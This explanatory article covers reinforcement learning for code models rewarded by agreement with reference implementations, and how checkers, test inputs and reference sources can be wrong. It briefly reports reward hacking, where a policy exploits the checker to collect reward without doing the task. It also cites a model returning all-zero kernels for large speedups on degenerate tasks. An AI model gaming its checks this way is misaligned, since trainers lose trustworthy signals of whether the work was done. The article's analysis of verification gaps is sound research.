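# Training Code Models by Running Their Programs Against a Reference Implementation

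## How a reference implementation can supply a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the output is a computer program, the reward can come from running it. One way to do this uses a reference implementation, a second program that the trainers treat as correct, so its outputs define the right answer for any input. A machine runs both programs on the same inputs and rewards the model when the outputs agree.

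Researchers classify this method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to imitate people's preferences between outputs, then uses that model's scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines RLVR the same way and cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an influential application.

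Most tasks in *Tulu 3* had answers that were easy to check, such as maths problems with a known final answer. Programming tasks are harder to check because endlessly many programs can solve the same problem. No checker can store them all, so it has to check what the program does.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. At the start of a training step, it receives a task statement, which may be an English description, slow code to speed up, or both. The policy then writes several programs for the task. Each program is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the policy samples its output at random.

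Each rollout then goes to the checker, which compiles the program if needed, generates a set of inputs (the stimulus), runs both the rollout and the reference on them, and compares the outputs. The reference and the rule for comparing outputs together form the oracle, a term from software testing for whatever decides whether an output is right. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if all the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

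Finally, the update raises the probability of the rollouts that did well and lowers the probability of the others. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. A pass therefore counts for more when most of the group failed, and a group in which every rollout failed contributes nothing to the update. The policy receives only the reward from the checker. It doesn't need access to the reference's code, although in some settings that code is part of the task statement.

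Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used this loop to train a large commercial model. Each task supplied a reference implementation. A generated program earned zero if it failed to compile or gave wrong output; otherwise, it earned a positive reward that increased with its speed. The share of test problems that GPT-5 solved correctly on a single attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, so this reward can substantially improve an already capable model. However, a solution counted as correct if it passed an automatic check.

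### An adder that wraps around

Suppose the task is to add two 8-bit numbers, each between 0 and 255, and to return an 8-bit result. The sum may not fit. A saturating adder handles this by stopping at 255. A wrapping adder starts again from zero at 256, like a clock passing twelve. The task statement requires saturation, and one rollout wraps:

```
reference:  min(a + b, 255)
rollout:    (a + b) % 256
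```

Given the inputs 20 and 30, the reference and the rollout both return 50. Given 200 and 100, the reference returns 255 and the rollout returns 44, so the checker detects a mismatch and the reward is 0.

The sum overflows for about half of all input pairs. For a given *a*, it overflows when *b* is at least 256 − *a*, which leaves *a* choices of *b*. Adding these up for *a* from 0 to 255 gives 32,640 overflowing pairs out of 65,536. The two programs differ on all of them, since a wrapped sum is never larger than 254. The failure rate θ, the probability that a wrong program disagrees with the reference on one input drawn from the test distribution, is therefore about 0.498. With ten independent uniform inputs, the rollout passes every test with probability (1 − θ)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and with twenty the probability is about one in a million.

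Whether the checker catches the bug depends on the test inputs as well as the bug itself. If the checker drew only numbers below 128, no sum would exceed 254, and the wrapping adder would pass every test. Passing a wrong program in this way is called a false acceptance. The checker could also fail a correct program, which is called a false rejection. This could happen here if the task statement didn't specify timing, a correct adder delivered its result slightly later than the reference, and the checker read the output too early.

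### Three settings

**Verilog modules.** Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits as modules, which are blocks with named input and output wires. The adder above would be a combinational module, whose outputs depend only on its present inputs. A sequential module also has memory, which it updates on the ticks of a clock, a signal that alternates between 0 and 1. A reset signal returns the memory to a known state. The stimulus for a sequential module must be a sequence of inputs over many ticks, because a counter's output at tick 500 depends on what happened at the previous 499. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a Verilog model with random stimulus and a reward of 1 or 0.

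**GPU kernels.** A GPU kernel is a low-level program that performs one computation in parallel on a graphics processor. The reference is ordinary code in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and the policy has to write a program that computes the same thing faster. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 such tasks, from single operations like matrix multiplication to whole networks. Its checker compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs of a prescribed shape and number format, and times both programs. Computers round fractional numbers, so two correct kernels may differ in the last digits, and the checker has to accept differences within a set tolerance. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a similar training environment, which returns a status such as pass, mismatch, runtime error or compilation error, and measures speed only for kernels that pass.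 It also identifies reward hacking, which means exploiting the checker to get the reward without doing the task, as a major failure mode in this setting.

**Contest programs.** In a programming contest, people submit programs that read an input and print an answer within a time limit. The inputs can be too large or intricate to write by hand, so organisers write programs to create them, which *CodeContests+* (2025) calls generators. They also write validators, which check that an input obeys the rules of the problem. The references are human solutions. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) run such solutions on generated inputs before training and store the results. Anyone who wants more inputs can run the solutions again to get the answers.

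### Other ways to score a program

Code models used to learn mainly by imitation. Given a problem, they learned to predict the text of a known solution one token (a word or fragment of one) at a time. In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues objected that this ignores unit tests, the stored pairs of input and expected output that come with many problems. They treated the language model as a policy and each token as an action, ran the finished program on the stored tests, and based the reward on the result, from failing to compile up to passing every test. To spread the reward over the tokens, they trained a second network to predict the test outcome and used its predictions. They decided against rewarding partial programs for resembling a known solution, because earlier work had found that such resemblance is a poor measure of correctness.

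A year later, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) added similarity back as a supplement in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, PPOCoder, combined the test result with two measures of overlap with a reference solution: how many fragments of its syntax tree reappear, and how closely the flow of data between variables matches. They reasoned that a single test result at the end of a long program gives the policy little to learn from. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. For code generation, their recommendation is roughly to put execution first wherever the program can run and to use similarity at most as an aid.

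#### Stored tests

Stored tests rightly reward a program's behaviour, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. CodeRL trained on APPS, a collection of coding problems with about twenty tests per problem. He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. A policy trained on such tests receives full reward for many of its wrong programs.

A runnable reference removes the need to know the answer in advance. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) depends on this. The policy sees a short Python function, which may contain a planted bug, and either declares it correct or proposes an input on which it fails. The checker runs the reference and the suspect function on that input. The counterexample is valid if the reference runs without error and the suspect function returns a different result, crashes or times out. The policy invents these inputs during training,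 so no stored list could hold all the answers.

What a reference does not supply is the input itself. Somebody, or some program, still has to find the pairs that overflow the adder.

#### Similarity to a solution

The adder shows what goes wrong with similarity. Here is another correct version:

```
255 if a > 255 - b else a + b
```

The correct version behaves exactly like the reference on all 65,536 pairs, yet the wrapping rollout is much closer to the reference by a count of character edits, so a reward for textual similarity would favour the bug. Comparing structure instead of characters does not fix this, since the correct version also has a different structure. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) describes the same problem in earlier Verilog training, where several methods used structural similarity as the reward even though one module can have many correct implementations. Its own method compares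 output signals with those of a reference module on random inputs, partly because the training data came without tests.

In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) measured how bad the problem is. They generated 1,024 random C programs, compiled them, and had a language model translate the machine code back into a higher-level form. Then they recompiled the translations and compared each one's checksum with the original's. They also computed BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures overlapping word sequences, and CodeBLEU, a variant that considers code structure. Correlations between these scores and a matching checksum ranged from −0.13 to 0.35. For code compiled without optimisation, one version of BLEU gave the wrong translations a slightly higher average score than the right ones (0.84 against 0.81). The study tested decompilation with one model, so the exact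 figures may not carry over to other tasks, but the mechanism is the same as in the adder.

#### A language model as judge

A judge model assesses a program by reading it and the task, without running anything. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on over 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution. In one of the three problem sets, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones when answering only yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering only yes or no, also rejected 58.5% of the correct programs in another set.

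These models are no longer current, and better ones presumably make fewer mistakes. But the verdict can also depend on things other than the program, which is a harder problem to fix. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code fixed and varied the wording of the prompt. One GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two candidates in a test-writing task fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the prompt included a distraction.

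The case for judges is strongest in large repositories, where setting up an environment to run each patch takes a lot of resources. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) required Claude Opus 4.5 to state its premises and trace each test through the code before deciding whether a patch matched a reference patch. On 200 patches, half of them correct, its decisions agreed with the real test results 93% of the time, compared with 73% for a text-similarity score whose threshold was tuned on the same data. That is accurate enough to take seriously as a substitute when running the code takes too many resources. But the experiment used execution as its standard, and the case for a substitute is weak where execution takes few resources, as it does for most tasks in the three settings above.

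### Agreement, equivalence and correctness

A passing verdict invites a stronger reading than it can support. Three claims about a program are easy to run together:

- **Agreement on samples:** the program and the reference gave matching outputs on the inputs that the checker tried.
- **Functional equivalence:** they give the same output on every permitted input. For programs with memory, such as sequential circuits, this covers every sequence of inputs.
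- **Correctness:** the program does what the person who set the task wanted.

The checker shows only that the two programs agree on the inputs tested. For the 8-bit adder, it could establish equivalence by trying all 65,536 input pairs, but two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ combinations, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for programs in general, as Näumann and colleagues note. Papers in this field do not always distinguish agreement on tests from equivalence. Zhu and colleagues define their reward as 1 when the generated module and the reference are functionally equivalent, but they measure only whether simulation finds a mismatch. Elsewhere they describe this more exactly as working "within our testbench environment". Ugare and Chandra avoid the problem by using the term "equivalent modulo tests".

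*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) observes that a model's code can pass its tests and still be wrong on inputs the tests leave out. For GPU kernels, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers added test cases and found that KernelBench had overstated correctness on its single-operation tasks by 31%. The KernelBench team has since released a revision that draws random inputs from several distributions.

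Testing on more inputs gives stronger evidence that a rollout is equivalent to the reference, but an equivalent rollout is still wrong if the reference is wrong. Suppose the reference adder mistakenly wraps on overflow when the task statement calls for saturation. A rollout that wraps would pass on every possible input despite being wrong, while one that saturates as instructed would earn 0. The fault can also lie in the task statement. Zhu and colleagues took their reference modules from GitHub and had a language model write the descriptions afterwards. If such a description said only "8-bit adder" and the module saturated, a policy that wrote a wrapping adder would have followed the description and still earned 0.

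## Where the reference implementations come from, and how they go wrong

A reference is useful only with a task statement that matches it, and trainers rarely start with both. Public repositories contain plenty of code but rarely describe it precisely enough to serve as a task statement. Contest problems come with both statements and solutions. When the task is to speed up a kernel or translate a program, the existing program is most of the task statement. The likely errors depend on whether the trainers had to create the task statement or the reference.

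### Scraped code and the round-trip filter

Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, to write descriptions of their GitHub modules, and some were badly wrong. One scraped module declares the inputs and outputs of a 32-bit divider and otherwise contains only comments, but DeepSeek-V3 described it as a working divider with an 11-stage pipeline. A policy that wrote a real divider from that description would have had to match a module that computes nothing.

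They address this with a round trip, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 receives only the description and writes a new module from it. The checker compares the new module with the scraped one, and the description and scraped module enter the reinforcement-learning data only if the two modules agree. In the earlier example of a saturating module described only as an "8-bit adder", the filter drops the pair if DeepSeek-R1 writes a wrapping adder.

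The first two steps produced about 150,000 examples, each with a description, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its code. Zhu and colleagues then removed tasks that two smaller coding models could solve, scraped modules that a synthesis tool couldn't turn into a circuit, and anything too similar to the benchmarks. That left 87,000 examples for supervised training, in which the policy learned to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and code. The round-trip check came after this stage, so the code that the policy imitated didn't have to agree with the scraped original.

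For reinforcement learning, they kept only the pairs that passed the round trip, then dropped the tasks the policy already solved in all five attempts. About 3,100 remained, or 2% of the original 150,000. The difficulty filters removed some of the others, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many descriptions were correct.

The round trip also discards good pairs when DeepSeek-R1 fails to solve the task, so every surviving task is one that an existing model can already solve. That matters little for a 7-billion-parameter policy learning from DeepSeek-R1, but it would be a real limitation when training a frontier model.

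### What the round-trip theorem assumes

Zhu and colleagues support the filter with a theorem. Let Y be a random scraped module, X the description that the first model writes for it, and Y′ the module that the second model writes from X. Modules that behave identically count as the same module. The theorem rests on an assumption with two halves:

- If the first model gives a certain description for a module with probability 1, that description is correct.
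- If the second model gives a certain module for a description with probability 1, that module implements the description correctly.

Under this assumption, if Y and Y′ are equivalent with probability 1, then X correctly describes Y and Y′ correctly implements X, also with probability 1.

The proof uses information theory. Y′ depends on Y only through X, so it can't carry more information about Y than X does. With H for entropy and I for mutual information, perfect agreement gives

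H(Y) = I(Y; Y′) ≤ I(Y; X) ≤ H(Y),

so X determines Y completely. However, a description can preserve all the information about a module and still be wrong, as Zhu and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose the first model describes every adder as a multiplier and every multiplier as an adder, and the second model makes the opposite swap. Every module survives the round trip, and every description is wrong.

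The assumption rules out such cases, and the theorem follows almost directly from it. If the round trip always recovers Y from X, then the second model produces Y from X with probability 1, and the second half of the assumption implies that the pair is correct, so the proof doesn't need the information theory. In effect, the theorem guarantees the filter only for models that never make the same mistake consistently.

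A full swap is unlikely, but milder shared misunderstandings are not. Suppose the scraped adder wraps on overflow, the description is only "8-bit adder", and DeepSeek-R1 also writes a wrapping adder because that is the usual kind. The pair passes the filter, and a policy that writes a saturating adder gets a reward of 0 for a reasonable reading of a description that doesn't mention overflow. The filter can't detect an omission that the second model fills in the same way as the original programmer. Both models also come from the same company, which makes shared habits more likely.

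The theorem also requires certainty, while the filter compares only one rewritten module per description with the original, using random inputs. When DeepSeek-V3 planted subtle bugs in sequential modules, the checker detected only 65% of them, so some surviving pairs probably contain modules that differ. The filter is a sensible heuristic, but the theorem does little to justify it.

### Training on unverified references

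To test whether the filter matters, Zhu and colleagues trained the same policy on 14,000 tasks that had not gone through the round trip, using DeepSeek-R1's own modules as references whether or not they were correct. They kept the training settings the same and again selected tasks for difficulty. The training reward stayed notably lower throughout than with the 3,100 checked tasks, and they concluded that accurate references are critical.

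This experiment doesn't establish that, though it may well be true. Wrong references lower the reward because correct rollouts earn 0 against them. But the round trip also removes tasks that DeepSeek-R1 can't solve, so the unchecked set was probably harder, which would also lower the reward. The two reward curves also measure agreement with different references. A policy that learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's mistakes would have earned more on the unchecked set while getting worse at Verilog. Benchmark scores for both policies would have been better evidence, but Zhu and colleagues report only reward and response length for this comparison.

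Stronger evidence comes from a neighbouring setting, in which a model repairs software repositories and stored tests decide the reward. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used a language model to judge whether each task had clear instructions and tests that matched them. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved in repeated attempts. A low reward can therefore result from bad tasks as well as hard ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two outside benchmarks and left a third about the same.

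### Human solutions, library code and original programs

For contest problems, people have already written both the statement and the solutions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used human solutions to produce the expected outputs for 224 such problems. They also ran each test suite on three randomly chosen solutions to see how much of the code it exercised. Having several solutions per problem helps because a mistake in one can show up as a disagreement with the others.

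A program shouldn't have to match the reference output when a problem has several valid answers. If a task asks for any shortest route between two towns and two routes tie, a correct program may print a different route from the reference. Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems for this reason. Trainers who want to keep such problems need a program that checks whether an answer is valid.

GPU tasks take their references from PyTorch. Its operators are in such wide use that serious bugs in them should be rare, but the people who assemble a benchmark can still combine good operators into a bad task. Three of KernelBench's 250 references return zero for every input:

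- **Task 23** averages the output of a group normalisation, a step that has already subtracted the average. What remains always averages to zero.
- **Task 80** reduces each row to its largest element, then subtracts the row's mean. The mean of a single element is that element, so the result is zero, and the last operation leaves zero unchanged.
- **Task 83** replaces every positive number with zero, then every negative number with zero.

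*KernelBench-Verified* reports that GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three tasks, with measured speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. A program that returns zeros is functionally equivalent to the reference, so these are not false acceptances, and no additional test could reject them. The fault is in the task, and a reward that grows with speed would be very high for a program that does no work.

*KernelBench-Verified* found three tasks whose outputs never changed by running every reference with three random seeds under each of four input distributions. Testing with a single distribution flagged more tasks, mostly deep networks whose outputs were close to the level of rounding error. *KernelBench-Verified* removed the three constant tasks but kept three others in which algebra allows a speedup of more than ten times, because their outputs still depend on the input. Anyone training a model could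 run this audit beforehand.

When the task is to translate a program or speed it up, the original program is the reference. There is no separate description to get wrong, and if the original has a bug, a faithful translation should reproduce it. For *ChipMATE*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) needed Python versions of the 87,000 Verilog examples from Zhu and colleagues, and checked each translation against the original module. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 17% at the first attempt and 35% within two. This route took more than 200 hours and over $2,000, and produced about 25,000 verified translations. A conventional conversion program then produced another 36,000 in under two hours. The drawback is that a translation must also match the original's accidental behavior, such as the value a circuit happens to output before its first reset, even if nobody cares about it.

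### References written by a model

Chip companies already use references that they don't fully trust. Verification engineers write a model of the circuit in a language such as Python, independently of the engineers who write the Verilog. When the model and the Verilog produce different results, the engineers work out which is wrong. Language models can now write such reference models, and *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) used them to create training tasks.

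In Wu and colleagues' system, one copy of the policy finds public code in a high-level language and turns it into a task statement and a reference. A second copy, given only the statement and the interface documentation, writes its own version. A third compares the two, checks the task against the source code and requests repairs. Apart from the check against the source, this is close to a round trip. Wu and colleagues started with 60 tasks and added 100 made this way. After training, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on 60 held-out tasks rose from 55.0% to 75.0%, compared with 73.3% after training on 540 human-reviewed tasks. That difference is one task, so the two methods did about equally well. The machine-made references were evidently good enough here, even though all three copies came from the same model and could have shared a misunderstanding.

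Wu and colleagues also dealt with statements that don't specify timing. For these, a tick-by-tick comparison rejects correct circuits that are smaller but slower, so their references have no clock. The checker records the inputs that the circuit accepts, runs the reference on them, and compares the results with the circuit's outputs under rules that allow different delays.

Other gaps are harder to anticipate. *The Verification Horizon* describes instructions that depend on private discussions, and tests that require a spelling mistake from the original code. A correct rollout then gets a reward of 0, while one that happens to reproduce the mistake, or an arbitrary choice made in those discussions, gets 1, so training makes reproducing them more likely.

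### Agreement without a trusted reference

Without a trusted reference, a trainer can still compare the policy's programs with each other. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the policy write test inputs from the problem statement, without expected outputs. They ran a group of rollouts on these inputs and scored each rollout by the fraction of inputs on which its output matched the group's most common output for that input.

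They then compared these scores with results on hidden tests. For Qwen3-4B, 92.0% of the programs that scored 0.5 or less were wrong, but so were 44.2% of those with a perfect score. For the larger Qwen3-8B, 51.9% of the programs with a perfect score were wrong. Agreement is still some evidence that a program is right, since only about a quarter of these models' attempts pass on average. But disagreement with the group is much stronger evidence that a program is wrong.

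This asymmetry affects training. When Xu and colleagues used the score directly as the reward for Qwen3-4B, its success rate on a single attempt rose slightly, from 26.0% to 27.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. The policy had become more uniform without becoming much more accurate. Their alternative ignores the higher-scoring half of each group and mostly lowers the probability of programs in the other half, with a limit on how random the policy can become. This raised the single-attempt rate to 36.7% and the 16-attempt rate to 46.3%. Consensus therefore seems usable for discouraging bad programs, but not as a replacement for a reference.

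In ChipMATE, Yu and colleagues use trusted answers during training but not afterwards. Once trained, one model writes Verilog and another writes a Python reference model, and they revise their work when the outputs differ. The largest part of the training reward depends on whether each program is correct, and a bonus for resolving a disagreement applies only if both programs are now correct. Another term rewards agreement even when both are wrong, but its weight is 0.5, compared with 10 for correctness.

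### Programs that fail together

Voting would produce reliable references if programs failed independently. If three programs each failed on one input in a thousand, at least two of them would fail on the same input for only about three inputs in a million. Software engineers once hoped to build highly reliable systems this way, by running several independently written versions of a program and taking the majority output.

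*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted "gold" program.

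The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision.

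Knight and Leveson suggested that the programs shared mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or because testing removes individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. They didn't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. The explanation about testing applies equally to a filter that keeps whatever two models agree on. Some supporters of the voting approach attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it.

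Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by giving the original specification to coding agents from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several agents.

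Some of the other failures are less clear-cut. The specification doesn't settle which of two complementary angles a program should compute. Both give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers under the prescribed tolerance. The reference used one angle, and two conditions failed in programs that used the other, so the checker may have been rejecting a legitimate reading.

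Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes, when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each of those tests.

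On contest problems, Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three programs improved reliability by 43% as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. When all three came from the same model, the figure was 27%, and using five programs didn't help. Changing the prompt made little difference. Their twelve models are mostly small or old by current standards, but the coding agents in the newer experiment also failed together. Failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, but the measure of overlap also tends to rise with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests.

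A reference made by voting is therefore likely to be better than a typical program from the same pool, especially if the pool contains programs from different models. Its remaining errors will tend to be ones that many models make, and the policy may well make them too. The checker would then reward the policy for those errors. More votes from the same model would do little to expose them, so human review is most valuable on edge cases, even when all the programs give the same output.

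## Generating the test inputs

The trainer must also choose test inputs. These must obey the rules of the task, since two correct programs may differ on an input that neither has to handle. They must also include cases where wrong programs fail. Small numbers, for example, never made the wrapping adder fail. The tests also have to be fast because the checker runs on every rollout.

### Verilog: clocks and resets

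Zhu and colleagues use the reference to generate test inputs for a Verilog module. Yosys, an open-source tool that analyses Verilog and turns it into circuits, lists the reference's input and output ports and the number of bits in each. For a combinational module, the checker then runs 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs, which amount to 100,000 separate tests because the module has no memory.

A sequential module needs more care because of its clock and reset. If the clock never changes, the module never updates its memory, and a rollout can match the reference without doing anything. If the reset stays on, the module never leaves its starting state, and a rollout that gets only that state right will pass. If the reset never comes on, the simulator may treat the memory's contents as unknown for the whole run, leaving no meaningful outputs to compare.

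Random resets can hide bugs in behavior that takes many ticks to reach. Suppose the reset is on for a random half of all ticks, and the module is a counter that should wrap around after 30 ticks. The counter gets that far only if 30 ticks in a row pass without a reset, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A rollout that wraps at the wrong value would almost certainly pass.

The checker therefore uses Yosys to find out which input is the clock and whether the module updates when the clock rises or falls. It also finds the reset signals, whether each one acts at once or waits for the clock, and whether a 1 or a 0 turns it on. For a module with at most one reset, the simulation then has two stages:

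1. The checker applies the reset properly at the start of each sequence, then feeds random values to the other inputs for 1,000 clock changes, or 500 full ticks. It does this for 100 sequences, which mainly test the module's normal operation.
2. It runs another 100 sequences of the same length with the reset switching at random, to test whether the rollout resets correctly at unexpected moments.

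If a module has several resets, the checker runs every combination that doesn't conflict. It compares outputs after each clock change, so a typical sequential module gets 200,000 comparisons. Running 32 simulations in parallel, the checker handles 15 modules per second.

These tests still miss some bugs. A timer that should go off after 1,000 ticks never does so in the first stage, because each sequence ends after 500. Adding more sequences wouldn't help, since each starts from reset. The tests are also likely to miss rare values. If a combinational module must respond to one particular 32-bit code, the chance that 100,000 uniform draws include it is about 1 in 43,000.

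A test written for that specific code would find the bug immediately. In *VeriReason*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined such directed tests with constrained random ones, which use random values that follow rules about what inputs are allowed. Each task has at least 100 test inputs. Before using a testbench, the program that drives the circuit and checks its outputs, they confirmed that it could distinguish known-good designs from known-bad ones. They also stored the reference's outputs, which makes checking faster because each rollout needs only one simulation. With so few inputs, choosing them well matters much more.

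### Testing the Verilog checker

Zhu and colleagues tested their checker for both kinds of error and compared it with testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3. To look for false rejections, they compared each reference with itself, so every failure was an error. Their checker failed 0.3% of the references, which they attributed to problems with the simulator and randomisation, while the DeepSeek-V3 testbenches failed 7.6%.

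The test for false acceptances used errors that DeepSeek-V3 had planted in sequential modules. The model-written testbenches caught only 40% of these, while the paper's own rule-based checker caught 65%, as mentioned earlier. The rule-based checker was clearly better on both tests, probably because it handles clocks and resets systematically. But it missed 35% of the planted errors, despite making some 200,000 comparisons per module.

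The true rate of false rejection could be well above 0.3%, because comparing a reference with itself can't show whether the checker rejects correct modules that work differently, for example by producing another value in a case the task statement leaves open. The 35% may include edits that never change the output. Excluding these would require showing that each edit counted changes the output for some input.

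### Contest programs: generators written by a model

Contest tests need generators because random numbers rarely make a valid input. A problem may require a connected road network, or a list whose length matches a number on the first line. Zhu and colleagues cite false-acceptance rates of up to 60% for the older method of using a few stored tests. That figure comes from the 2022 paper on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest programming.

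Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, built stronger tests for a DeepMind collection of 12,275 contest problems. The collection includes solutions submitted by contestants, some correct and some wrong, and they used the ones in Python. For each problem, the procedure works as follows:

1. A language model reads the problem statement and one correct human solution, then writes a Python program that generates inputs. It does this ten times independently.
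2. Each generator produces 15 inputs, a mixture of edge cases, small cases and ordinary cases. This gives up to 150 candidate tests.
3. Up to ten human solutions run on each set of 15 inputs. The set survives only if at least two solutions give identical outputs on all 15, and those outputs become the expected answers.
4. The surviving tests then run on the correct human solutions. A test becomes a candidate for removal if more than 20% of the solutions run out of time, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer.

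The model never writes an expected output, so its mistakes lead to bad inputs, not directly to wrong answers. About 73% of the generators passed the third step and produced 430,215 tests in total. In a second round, Chambon and colleagues generated larger inputs for measuring speed. The agreement rule is fairly weak because two human solutions can share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. The fourth step removes the resulting test only if enough of the other solutions disagree with it.

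It is harder to interpret a new test that a supposedly correct solution fails. The test may break the rules of the problem, the solution may be wrong, or the problem may have several valid answers. On the 257 problems that Chambon and colleagues examined before the fourth step, the new tests reduced the average pass rate of wrong solutions from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

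Some of that fall came from more accurate verdicts. On one problem, the new tests rejected 26 wrong solutions that had previously passed, along with three solutions labelled correct, and manual inspection supported these rejections. But on another problem, most of the correct solutions failed because the generated inputs took too long to process.

Chambon and colleagues handled the uncertain cases by dropping whole problems. They kept a problem only if it retained at least five correct solutions, lost no more than 25% of its original correct solutions, and let no more than 5% of its wrong solutions pass. This makes the remaining labels cleaner, but they acknowledge that strict filtering can favour easy problems whose original tests were already good enough.

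Of the 12,275 problems, 2,723 remained. Most of the losses came before test generation. Removing malformed statements and overlaps with benchmarks, requiring both correct and wrong Python solutions, and re-running those solutions left 3,928 problems. Test generation and the later filters removed another 1,205.

### GPU kernels: five inputs of one shape

Each KernelBench task includes a function that creates the input tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. The function fixes each tensor's shape (the length of each dimension) and number format, because the best kernel depends on both. The five random inputs in KernelBench's standard check therefore differ only in their values.

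Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, studied what a check with one fixed input shape can miss. Sarkar tested 15 correct kernels and nine that each had a planted bug, modelled on errors that language models are known to make. All nine buggy kernels passed a fixed-shape check. Sarkar then fuzzed all 24 kernels, running them on many automatically generated inputs with varying shapes and two number formats. Fuzzing caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels. An extended set of 26 kernels got the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

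One of the bugs, in a softmax kernel, appears only with some input shapes. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, by replacing each number *x* with *e*ˣ and dividing by the sum of these new values. A GPU kernel processes the row in blocks of a fixed size and has to pad the last block if the row doesn't fill it. The padding should be −∞, which adds nothing to the sum because *e* to the power −∞ is 0. The buggy kernel pads with 0, so each padded position adds *e*⁰ = 1 to the sum.

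When a row of three zeros is placed in a block of four, the correct output is 1/3 for each element, but the buggy kernel returns 1/4. When a row of 256 elements fills its block exactly, there is no padding and the bug has no effect. The kernel passed all ten tests on regular shapes like this but failed six of ten on boundary shapes, which include lengths such as 3.

Fuzzing caught all nine bugs, but varying the shapes was only part of the reason. Six of the bugs, such as a missing factor of ½ in a standard formula, give wrong results at almost any shape. Sarkar says they passed earlier tests because the tolerance was larger than the error, and the fuzzing tests used tighter tolerances. The bugs were planted, so the result can't be used to estimate how often model-written kernels contain such bugs.

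KernelBench specifies the exact tensors that a kernel must handle, so a kernel that fails only at other shapes arguably still does what the task requires. Trainers who want more general kernels have to put other shapes into the task statement as well as the tests.

The choice of numbers matters even when the shape stays the same. Many KernelBench tasks draw their inputs from between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with 0, so a kernel that wrongly leaves it out still gives the right answer on these inputs. Testing more inputs from the same range wouldn't expose the bug.

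Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, estimated how many faults the standard five inputs miss. They planted 10,303 small faults, one at a time, in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks, and kept the 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose, which excluded harmless edits. The standard inputs missed 16.9% of these.

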